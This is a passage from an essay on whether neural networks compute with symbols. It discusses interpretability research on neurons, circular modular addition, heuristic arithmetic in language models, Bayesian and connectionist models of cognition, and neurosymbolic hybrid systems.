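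For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron twice, once for positive activity and once for negative. Older networks set negative values to zero, but many current ones do not, and *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) criticises researchers for still assuming that only positive values carry information. From preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many that appear to mix unrelated jobs acquired them in related steps during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

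As Cammarata acknowledges, these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much attention one pays to weak activity. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers tests that depend less on such judgements. AI agents described what each neuron in a related model does. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This test is demanding because a description that only summarised known examples would be a poor guide to new and more extreme ones. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that mix unrelated things.

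*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons output instead of what activates them. Whenever a neuron in a transformer is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two otherwise unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases its output promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

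The first of two main objections is that strong activity may be a poor guide to what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activity accounts for only a very small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker activity often has very different causes. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that most of the influence comes from the top and bottom 3 per cent of values. The studies may disagree partly because they use different cutoffs for strong activity. Until someone applies both methods to the same model, it is safest to treat the 90 per cent estimate as a claim about strong activity only.

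The second objection concerns the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues could silence the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons they tested at each step while increasing the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 for each token. A complete explanation of one predicted word could therefore be extremely long, even if every neuron in it were easy to understand. These results do not show that any neuron is mixed.

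Superposition may occur in only some parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where there is much more need to save space, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This would explain why neurons can be readable even though sparse autoencoders are useful elsewhere. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of learned features, so there is less need for such tools even among the neurons.

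The code would still be distributed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Similarly, in Smolensky's cup of coffee example, each unit has a clear meaning, but the coffee is represented by a pattern over several units. The 2026 findings threaten the stronger claim that only whole patterns have meaning. Eliminativists can no longer rely on that claim to rule out symbols, but parts with clear meanings need not be symbols.

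### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a dial with 113 numbers and worked out how it did so. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour dial.

The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. This is correct, since 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. The procedure gets this answer without subtracting 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

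A network stores an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 7 the two numbers are (−0.87, −0.5), and for 8 they are (−0.5, −0.87). The first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores every answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The score is 1 for 3 o'clock and 0.87 for both 2 and 4 o'clock. On a dial with 113 numbers, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the correct answer.

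The network therefore uses several circles with steps of different sizes. A second circle for the 12-hour dial might have steps of 150 degrees. There 7 is at 330 degrees, 8 is at 120, and the sum is again 90, which is where 3 is. Adding up the scores from both circles separates the right answer from its neighbours:

| Answer | Circle with 30° steps | Circle with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
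| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles. When they removed all five from its calculations, its performance fell to chance. When they kept only the circles in the final scores, its error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each mostly followed a single circle.

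They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these pairs but got most others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The change inside the network was more gradual than its accuracy suggested. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, while the memorised answers still dominated, and accuracy jumped only as training removed those answers.

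Later researchers found that some networks average the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, and doubling that gives 450 degrees, which is equivalent to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The average of 1 and 2 lies directly opposite, at 45 degrees, and doubling that also gives 90 degrees. Every pair with the same answer therefore has its average on the same line through the centre. Researchers call this the "pizza" method and the original one the "clock".

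McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles a theorem about remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each circle similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the right answer is in every group. On a dial with 66 numbers, a circle whose step is 11/66 of a turn puts numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 at exactly the same point. With 67 numbers and a step of 11/67 of a turn, they land only near one another, so the theorem holds approximately, but the network can still get every answer right if it has enough circles.

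Circular addition also occurs in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add with pictures. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), networks learned modular addition and subtraction in several invented languages, and for each language a few such wave patterns were necessary and sufficient for the task. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) helps explain when the method appears. If a model has to write a long sum in blocks of three digits, each block requires addition modulo 1,000. In 1,700 + 2,800, for example, the last blocks add up to 1,500, and the model has to write 500. Models trained to add in this way developed circular codes. Models that could write the whole answer as one token could solve the task in other ways,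 and whether they developed circular codes varied with the method used to adjust their weights.

### An exact procedure without discrete states

The circular method resembles a symbolic one in two ways. It is systematic, because it works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data. It also has a rule built in, as the calculator does, because different parts of the network carry out the steps of the trigonometric formulas.

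But a symbol system works on discrete tokens throughout, whereas only the input and output of this network are discrete. The codes for 7 and 8 have no constituents that rules could rearrange, and the network multiplies and adds continuous quantities, as a slide rule adds lengths. Exact answers are therefore poor evidence that a system uses symbols. Smolensky's limitivism holds that networks approximate exact symbolic rules, but the exact method that this network approximates is geometric.

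An implementationalist can correctly reply that the network implements modular addition, since each of the 12 angles corresponds to one number and adding angles corresponds to adding numbers. The mapping is also simple enough to avoid the objection that it, rather than the network, performs the computation. However, the procedure has only one step, "add and wrap around", so we learn little from it beyond the fact that the network gets the right answers.

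A more detailed rule would be "add the numbers, then subtract 12 if the total is more than 12". It predicts every answer of the undamaged network but is wrong about what happens inside. A system that followed this rule but lost the second step would answer 15 to 7 + 8. If the network lost its first circle, the closest alternatives to 3 would be 8 and 10, its neighbours on the remaining circle. Turning the result on the first circle from 90 to 105 degrees would make that circle support 3 and 4 equally, although the rule has no state between them. Explaining these mistakes requires knowing about the circles.

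### Ordinary arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, including Llama3-8B, answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out their working. They found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to produce the answers.

Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One is active in subtraction problems when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. It can do this using a rough weighted sum of the two inputs, without the exact answer. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Nikankin and colleagues call such a neuron a heuristic and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

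A simplified case shows how crude patterns can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers from 140 to 160, and a third boosts answers that end in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three, so it wins, although none of them singles it out. If the second neuron failed, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type and compared problems that fitted the pattern with problems that did not. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on the others. Some accuracy should remain if each answer depends on several heuristics. The researchers also switched off several types of neurons together, choosing neurons that matched a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that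 did not match.

In a sense each heuristic is a small rule: if the answer is in this range, favour these numbers. The mechanism is similar to the learner that Pinker and Prince sketched for the past tense, in which many candidate rules compete. A list of these rules would leave out their strengths. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model's mistakes to occur on problems with too few relevant heuristics, but such problems had more of them on average. On those problems, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. The rule taught at school would leave out even more, since it would lead us to expect mistakes in borrowing from the next column, and this mechanism has no columns.

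The researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognise, so the method might overlook an unfamiliar procedure. The models read each number up to about 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. A model that reads single digits, or one that writes out its working, might well use something closer to the school method.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features instead of neurons to trace how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The number that fits both is 95. The model does not need to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because the estimate already determines the tens digit.

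The last-digit path looks fairly symbolic. It works like an entry in an addition table, and Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in quite different texts, including one where the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. It is also addition with wrap-around, as on a dial with ten numbers. The size path is a matter of degree, and a rule description would leave it out. Yet it determines which errors occur. An estimate that is too low should produce 85, and one that is too high should produce 105. Forgetting to carry would also give 85, but it would not explain 105. Explaining the whole mechanism therefore means combining two partial models, one discrete and one continuous.

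Models do not always use the geometry that seems natural for a task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as hours and months, with ordinary base-10 addition, even though a circular code would suit them.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude answered that it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Textbooks explain addition this way, and the model had presumably learned the explanation from such texts. It had separately learned the method it actually used, which its explanation did not describe.

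## What each kind of description helps us understand

Claude was wrong when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but carrying the 1 is still a good explanation of why the answer is 95. An explanation can answer one question well and another badly. People who study a trained network may want to know why it succeeds, how it does so, when it will fail, how it learned, or how to change it. Symbolic and connectionist descriptions differ in how well they answer these questions.

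### A network that cannot add two nines

A network might add two-digit numbers correctly, except that its answer is one too low when both numbers end in 9. It would give 67 for 29 + 39, for example, instead of 68. Nine of the 90 two-digit numbers end in 9, so the network would get 81 of the 8,100 possible sums wrong, or 1 per cent.

Suppose researchers look inside and find that one group of units adds the tens digits, while a single unit adds the last digits. That unit's activity cannot rise above 17, so the answer is

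10 × (sum of the tens digits) + (sum of the last digits, or 17 if that is smaller).

Only 9 + 9 exceeds the ceiling. No training example contained two numbers ending in 9, so training never corrected the fault.

| Question | Answer from "it adds" | Answer from the units and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Why is it right about 45 + 23? | 68 is the sum | The weights produce 68 |
| How does it get there? | None | It adds tens and last digits separately |
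| When will it fail? | Never | When the last digits total 18 |
| How did it learn? | Correct sums pushed it towards adding | No example pushed against the ceiling |
| How can one repair it? | Train it on more sums | Halve the weights into the last-digit unit and double the weight out of it |

"It adds" better explains why the network succeeds. Someone who traced every weight while the network worked on 45 + 23 would see why it produced 68, but not why 68 was right. "It adds" also explains the direction of training. But it wrongly predicts that the network will produce 68 for 29 + 39, and it doesn't reveal the limit of 17. A description of the units explains this mistake and suggests a precise repair. Halving the unit's incoming weights keeps its activity at 9 or below, and doubling its outgoing weight restores the right total without changing any answer that was already correct.

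### Starting with the problem

The description "it adds" also applies to an abacus, a calculator and a second network trained from different starting weights, whereas a list of the first network's weights applies only to that network. Knowing that the network adds also lets people reason about sums nobody has tried, for instance that swapping the two numbers should not change the answer.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, built a research strategy on such advantages. They argued that psychologists should first ask what problem the mind faces and what an ideal solution would be, and only then how the brain might approximate it. They were mainly interested in problems where people have to draw conclusions from too little evidence. The ideal solution is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

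p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

Here p(h) is the probability of the hypothesis beforehand, and p(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a child hears the word "dax" applied to three Dalmatians and wonders whether it means "dog" or "Dalmatian". The child starts out thinking "dog" is ten times as likely, and one dog in ten is a Dalmatian. If the speaker picked three daxes at random to show the child, all three were certain to be Dalmatians if "dax" means "Dalmatian", but the chance of that was only 1 in 1,000 if it means "dog". "Dalmatian" is now 100 times as likely as "dog". If the three animals happened to walk past and the speaker named each one, their breed is no evidence about the word's meaning, and "dog" remains ten times as likely. In experiments that Griffiths and colleagues cite, preschoolers and even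 infants drew narrower conclusions when someone had chosen the examples from the category than when the examples came up by accident. The calculation explains why it is sensible to treat the two cases differently, which a list of connection weights would not explain.

The strategy also lets researchers compare different forms of knowledge. In one task, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins had some property and judged whether all mammals had it. A model that arranged the animals in a family tree predicted people's judgements better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. In another task, people learned that a type of artefact had turned up near Houston, Durham and Orlando, and judged whether it was likely to be found near all major American cities. This time the spatial model did better. Griffiths and colleagues objected that connectionists commit in advance to a single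 form of knowledge, namely graded patterns of activity shaped by gradual learning.

None of this requires people to apply Bayes' rule in their heads. One can describe the training of an ordinary network as a search for the most probable weights given the examples. Back-propagation carries out this search by adjusting each weight slightly in response to the error, without listing the possible weights or applying the rule, even though the description makes the search sound far too hard for a brain.

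### Starting with the mechanism

McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, argued the opposite in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They compared thought to an anthill, whose elaborate passages form because ants just move grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest. In their view, explaining behaviour by rules, concepts and hypotheses is the same mistake as crediting the ants with a blueprint. Such notions are sometimes useful approximations, but they often mislead researchers about what produces the behaviour.

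Even the units of language lack sharp boundaries. English speakers pronounce almost no t in "softly" but more of one in "swiftly", and "memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three. A pattern of activity can be present to a degree, but a theory that treats sounds and syllables as tokens in a symbol system has to count each one as either present or absent.

Their best evidence is a mistake babies make. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy under one lid, A, and the baby retrieves it. The experimenter then hides the toy under a second lid, B, while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, babies of eight to ten months reach for A again. The traditional explanation, from the psychologist Jean Piaget, is that babies this age do not yet believe objects exist independently of their own actions.

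The rival explanation is a model of reaching in which a field of units codes the possible directions of a reach. Seeing the toy go under B raises the activity for B, but during the delay the memory of earlier reaches raises the activity for A, which then suppresses B. Experiments confirmed the model's predictions that the error would depend on the delay, the number of earlier reaches and how eye-catching the lids were. Babies also reach back to A in some versions with no toy at all, and a change of posture before the last reach can make the error disappear. Lacking a belief about objects would not explain either result. Babies might still lack the belief, but this error is poor evidence that they do.

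Connectionist models can also describe how people acquire and lose knowledge, whereas a description of the ideal solution to a problem includes no stages of learning and no parts that could be damaged. One network learned simple facts, such as that a canary can fly, through small corrections to its weights. It distinguished plants from animals before it distinguished kinds of animal. Dogs were the most common animals in its training, so for a while it labelled a goat "dog". McClelland and colleagues point out that children go through similar stages, and that the model also reproduces the gradual breakdown of knowledge in semantic dementia, a disease that destroys people's grasp of what words and things mean.

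Time pressure can also affect how people learn to make predictions. In one experiment, people who had plenty of time could reason correctly from a story about causes. When people had to respond very quickly to events with the same statistics, they seemed to learn by something like gradual changes in connection weights. The ideal solution was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

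### Disagreements about the facts

The two groups ask different questions, but they also disagree about how people revise their beliefs, which makes their positions harder to reconcile. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that a child who hears that dolphins look like fish but are really mammals might immediately change many other beliefs about dolphins. Such a change is easy for a learner with an explicit tree of categories and hard for a network. McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorise such a sentence, but that deep changes in their knowledge take years and new beliefs coexist with older, inconsistent ones. Researchers could test these claims by measuring how much a single sentence changes someone's other judgements.

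McClelland and colleagues also complained that separating the levels makes a theory too easy to defend. Its supporters can count every fact that fits as evidence for the theory and attribute the rest to a procedure that nobody has specified yet. They could defend "it adds" against any wrong answer this way. The complaint is fair unless they specify in advance where the approximation will fail.

Griffiths and colleagues thought it more dangerous to commit to the wrong mechanism. Most networks are far simpler than real brains, and small differences in how neurons work could make a large network behave quite differently. They also pointed out that researchers might build a network that solves a problem without knowing how or why it works.

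That last warning has held up well, since the field is now in exactly this position with large language models. In 2010 they also thought that models combining explicit structure with statistics came closest to human performance in language, vision and reasoning, but neural networks have since overtaken those models in all three.

### Symbols for the problem, networks for the procedure

In 2025 Griffiths and a different group of co-authors made the proposal mentioned earlier, that symbols describe the problem and networks describe the procedure. They illustrate it with Marr's example of bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how. Logic can likewise describe either the ideal answer to a problem or the steps someone takes to reach it, and behaviour that fits it does not show which of the two the logic describes.

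Under this proposal, knowing which symbol systems a language model learned to approximate helps explain what it does. The proposal also fits the network that adds on a dial, which solves a symbolic problem with a geometric procedure.

The proposal by Griffiths and colleagues fits some other networks less well. Llama3-70B passes on a marker for "same as the first word", and GPT-OSS represents sentences and sums in a way that lets researchers edit one word or number at a time. Both findings concern procedures, which look at least partly symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this, since they expect current networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbol systems and using no symbols at all. Their proposal therefore doesn't settle the dispute over procedures, but shifts it from behaviour to what happens inside the networks.

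People can also disagree about what problem a learner is trying to solve. McClelland and colleagues doubted in 2010 that children learning a language are trying to find grammatical rules, or that people learning about the world are trying to find the right structure for it. For example, predatory birds, fish and mammals share properties that don't follow the family tree of species, and a learner who chose that tree as the right structure would miss them. If these doubts are justified, even the top level is not purely symbolic.

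The adding network shows how hard it can be to identify which problem a system is solving. Its training examples are consistent with ordinary addition, but they are equally consistent with a function that gives one less than the sum when both numbers end in 9. The network makes 81 mistakes if the problem is addition and none if it is the other function. We call those 81 answers mistakes because the network's designers wanted sums, a fact that neither the examples nor the weights contain. Psychologists cannot settle the question by asking what the designers wanted, because nobody designed the human mind.

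Marr's scheme runs mostly downwards, from the problem to a procedure, then to the hardware. *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure* (2023) points out that the scheme largely omits how a procedure might emerge from the level of neurons. This is a serious gap for trained networks, because their procedures come from many small changes to weights, and nobody chose those procedures to suit the problem.

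### Rules that only summarise behaviour

Engineers often explain a network by fitting rules to its outputs. They might train a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, to give the same outputs as the network. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, 79 of which extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks. The extracted rules usually approximate what a network does. The review lists among the field's open problems how to measure, at large scale, whether explanations capture the causes of a network's behaviour.

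Other methods explain one answer at a time. Sawant and Krejčí describe a popular one called LIME, which makes small changes to the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A simplified version, applied to the adding network near 29 + 39, might use four sums:

| Sum | Network's answer | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 28 + 38 | 66 | 66.25 |
| 29 + 38 | 67 | 66.75 |
| 28 + 39 | 67 | 66.75 |
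| 29 + 39 | 67 | 67.25 |

The formula starts at 66.25 and adds 0.5 each time either number goes up by one. After rounding, it matches the network on all four sums. But no part of the network adds halves, and the formula would soon give wrong answers as the numbers moved further from those in the four sums.

A rule can match all of a network's answers and still misdescribe how the network computes them. "Add, then subtract one if both numbers end in 9" correctly predicts the network's answers to all 8,100 sums, but it describes the workings of a different network, one with a faultless adder and a separate unit that detects two 9s and lowers the answer. Silencing that unit would correct the second network's errors, but the first network has no such unit. Lowering the first network's ceiling from 17 to 16 would make it fail on 8 + 9 as well, which we would not expect from the rule.

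Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) formalise this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer, over the range of inputs it is meant to cover. Checking this match still requires a mapping between steps and activity, which raises the difficulties that Sutter and colleagues found.

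### Whether people can grasp the mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that performs well on new data contains a single true explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were wildly false. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond to anything in the world. It would also be a miracle, in their view, if a researcher's explanation predicted the activity at every layer and the effects of interventions without coming close to the network's real procedure.

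This is good reason to think a successful account is not a fluke, but it does not show that only one account can succeed. The small "exclusive or" network that Méloux and colleagues studied matched two different procedures perfectly. Success may also have less impressive causes. The adding network is right 99 per cent of the time despite its ceiling, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb.

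Even if a true explanation exists, people might be unable to follow it. A network may use unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort. It may also use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but cannot be translated into terms humans understand. Explanatory optimism is their name for the view that people need not worry much about such concepts. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this research cannot succeed unless at least the weak version is true. They present explanatory optimism as a conjecture, do not argue for it, and leave the class of complexity for others to define.

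Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to the principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But someone can simulate a network without understanding it. A patient person with enough paper could do all of the network's multiplications and additions by hand and get the right output with no idea why it was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves connect understanding with compression. An explanation has to be shorter than the facts it covers, and in a form that people can use, which a compressed computer file is not. Being able to simulate a network does not guarantee that such an explanation exists.

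Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a short mechanistic explanation exists for large models. Such models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists do not make forecasts by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture its behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Short explanations also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

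The argument about size is weaker than it looks. Much of a model's size may come from storing separate facts, and researchers can explain how it stores and looks up facts without listing them all. They can also explain one ability at a time, although large models use so many neurons for each token that even those explanations could be very long. The argument about rare cases is stronger, because the description "it adds" leaves out the 1 per cent of sums that a safety inspector would want to know about.

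Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite several disappointing results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision, but in 2020 researchers gave some of a network's layers random values and found that the maps barely changed. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to other kinds when they used a different collection of texts. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months tracing how its model Chinchilla performed a single task, and the parts they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

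Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from this research were "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in 2025, since Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a network does modular addition. That conclusion is harder to defend now that researchers can plan edits to GPT-OSS that usually have the predicted effect. But these successes involve either small networks or narrow tasks, so they do little to support the hope that we can explain everything a large model does.

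Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead looking for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. People can learn how to change a model this way without learning how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires an account that covers the exceptions, which are the hardest part to compress.

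## Systems built from symbolic and neural parts

An engineer who needs sums that are always right can have a neural network read the handwritten numbers on a form and pass them to an ordinary calculator program, which will add 29 and 39 correctly every time it receives them. This is a hybrid system, built from separate symbolic and neural parts. Researchers usually discuss such systems under the broader name "neurosymbolic AI", which still lacked a generally accepted formal definition according to *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025). *Symbolic Neural Generation with Applications to Lead Discovery in Drug Design* (2025) distinguishes hybrid systems, whose neural and symbolic components remain distinct, from unified ones, which merge them.

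### How the parts meet

Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic designs into six types, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises. For the dispute about mechanisms, three arrangements matter most.

In the first, a network feeds a rule engine. Suppose the network classifies two handwritten digits, giving the first a 0.9 probability of being 1 and a 0.1 probability of being 7, and the second a 0.8 probability of being 2 and a 0.2 probability of being 3. A rule for addition then gives the total 3 a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the total is labelled 3 in the training data, back-propagation can adjust the network to raise this probability, even though the individual digits are unlabelled. The rule doesn't change. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, stress that the symbolic part needn't consist of smooth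 functions for this to work, as long as the final probability varies smoothly with the network's outputs.

The network can also satisfy the rule without reading the digits. If it is trained only on the constraint that the first two digits add up to a third, it can label every digit 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Marra and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a driving system must stop for both red lights and pedestrians. It may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, because the right action is the same. The mistake matters if someone reuses the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Anyone can follow the rules in such a system step by step, but Marra and colleagues point out that this does not explain how the network produced the symbols to which the rules are applied.

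In the second arrangement, a symbolic program calls a network. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves and replies. There are far too many to examine them all, so it uses networks to pick out moves worth exploring and to estimate who is winning. A bad estimate may make the program miss a good move, but it cannot produce an illegal one, because the search considers only legal moves.

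The third arrangement compiles rules into a network. The threshold unit that computes the logical "and" is a compiled version of "if A and B, then C". More often, engineers build the rule into the training. To teach "if there is a pedestrian, stop", they might add a penalty equal to the probability of a pedestrian times the probability of not stopping. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a pedestrian and 0.6 for stopping, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and training reduces it. Afterwards there is no separate symbolic part, so under the strict definition the result is an ordinary network that was trained with the help of rules. Training can trade this penalty off against other goals, so the network isn't guaranteed to follow the rule. To enforce it, engineers have to keep the rule outside the network as a "shield" that checks each action, and the shield works only if the system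 detects the pedestrian.

Explicit rules sometimes help a system generalize beyond its training. Marra and colleagues cite systems that learned to add short numbers and then did better than purely neural ones on longer numbers. But the rules also add computation. Two images of digits have 100 possible pairs of readings, and ten images have ten billion combinations, so an engine that considered each in turn would soon become impractical.

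### A hybrid model of human memory

Psychologists have built hybrids to model people. One of the best known is ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have developed since the early 1990s. It stores facts as small structured records called chunks and acts by rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". Chunks and rules also carry continuous numerical values that determine what comes to mind and how quickly. These values come from equations rather than a trained network, so ACT-R is a hybrid only in a loose sense. A rival architecture, Ron Sun's CLARION, pairs explicit rules with neural networks.

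In an experiment that Anderson published in 1974, people memorised sentences such as "the hippie is in the park" and then judged whether test sentences were among them. Some people and places appeared in only one sentence, others in two or three. An ACT-R model of the task works roughly like this:

1. A rule responds to the new sentence by reading the person and the place.
2. Another rule requests a fact about them from memory.
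3. Memory returns the most active chunk.
4. If the chunk matches the sentence, a rule presses "yes". If not, another rule presses "no".

Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about a twentieth of a second. The time for the third step varies:

activation = B + ½(S − ln f₁) + ½(S − ln f₂)

retrieval time = F × e^(−activation)

Here f₁ is the number of memorised facts about the person, f₂ is the number about the place, and S and F are constants. B depends on past uses of the fact. Each use contributes 1/√t, where t is the number of seconds since that use, and B is the logarithm of the total. A use 100 seconds ago contributes 0.1 and a use 4 seconds ago contributes 0.5, so a fact with both uses has a total of 0.6 and is retrieved six times as fast as a fact with only the older one.

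If B is the same for all the facts, retrieval time is proportional to √(f₁ × f₂), so it should triple when the person and the place each appear in three facts instead of one. If retrieval takes 0.13 seconds when both appear once, and everything else takes 0.98, the formula predicts total times of 1.11 seconds in that case, 1.21 when one appears once and the other three times, and 1.37 when both appear three times. People took about 1.11, 1.19 and 1.36 seconds. Two constants chosen to fit the data can always match two of these figures, so only one figure tests the formula. The fit is a little worse when both appear twice: the formula gives 1.24 seconds, and people took about 1.20.

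The rules alone would predict the same time for every "yes", since the same rules act each time. They are still needed, because the equations do not specify that people read, retrieve, compare and respond in that order. Each rule also has a graded quantity, its utility. When several rules apply, the one with the highest utility is usually chosen, and its utility then moves part of the way towards the reward that follows. With a learning rate of 0.2, a utility of 5 rises to 6 after a reward of 10.

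In 2002 Niels Taatgen and Anderson applied ACT-R to the English past tense. Their model could recall a past tense, form one by analogy with another verb, or leave the verb unchanged. By repeatedly using analogy, it acquired a rule for adding -ed, which then competed with memories of irregular forms, much as in Pinker and Prince's dual-route account. The model went through a phase of errors like "goed" without the sudden influx of regular verbs that Pinker and Prince had criticised in the 1986 network's training. But modellers write ACT-R's starting strategies by hand and can adjust its constants, so a good fit shows only that people could work this way.

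### The exchange in *Noema*

Two 2022 essays in the magazine *Noema* debated whether AI needs a symbolic part. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun accepted that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but argued that networks can learn to do so, as children learn algebra. They held that people invented symbols to coordinate their activities, that most thinking doesn't use them, and that a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck.

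Browning and LeCun admitted that the neural networks of the time were unreliable. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel, which is another instance of the binding problem. They considered this a problem that networks could overcome, as they had overcome others before, but thought Gary Marcus would see it as insurmountable.

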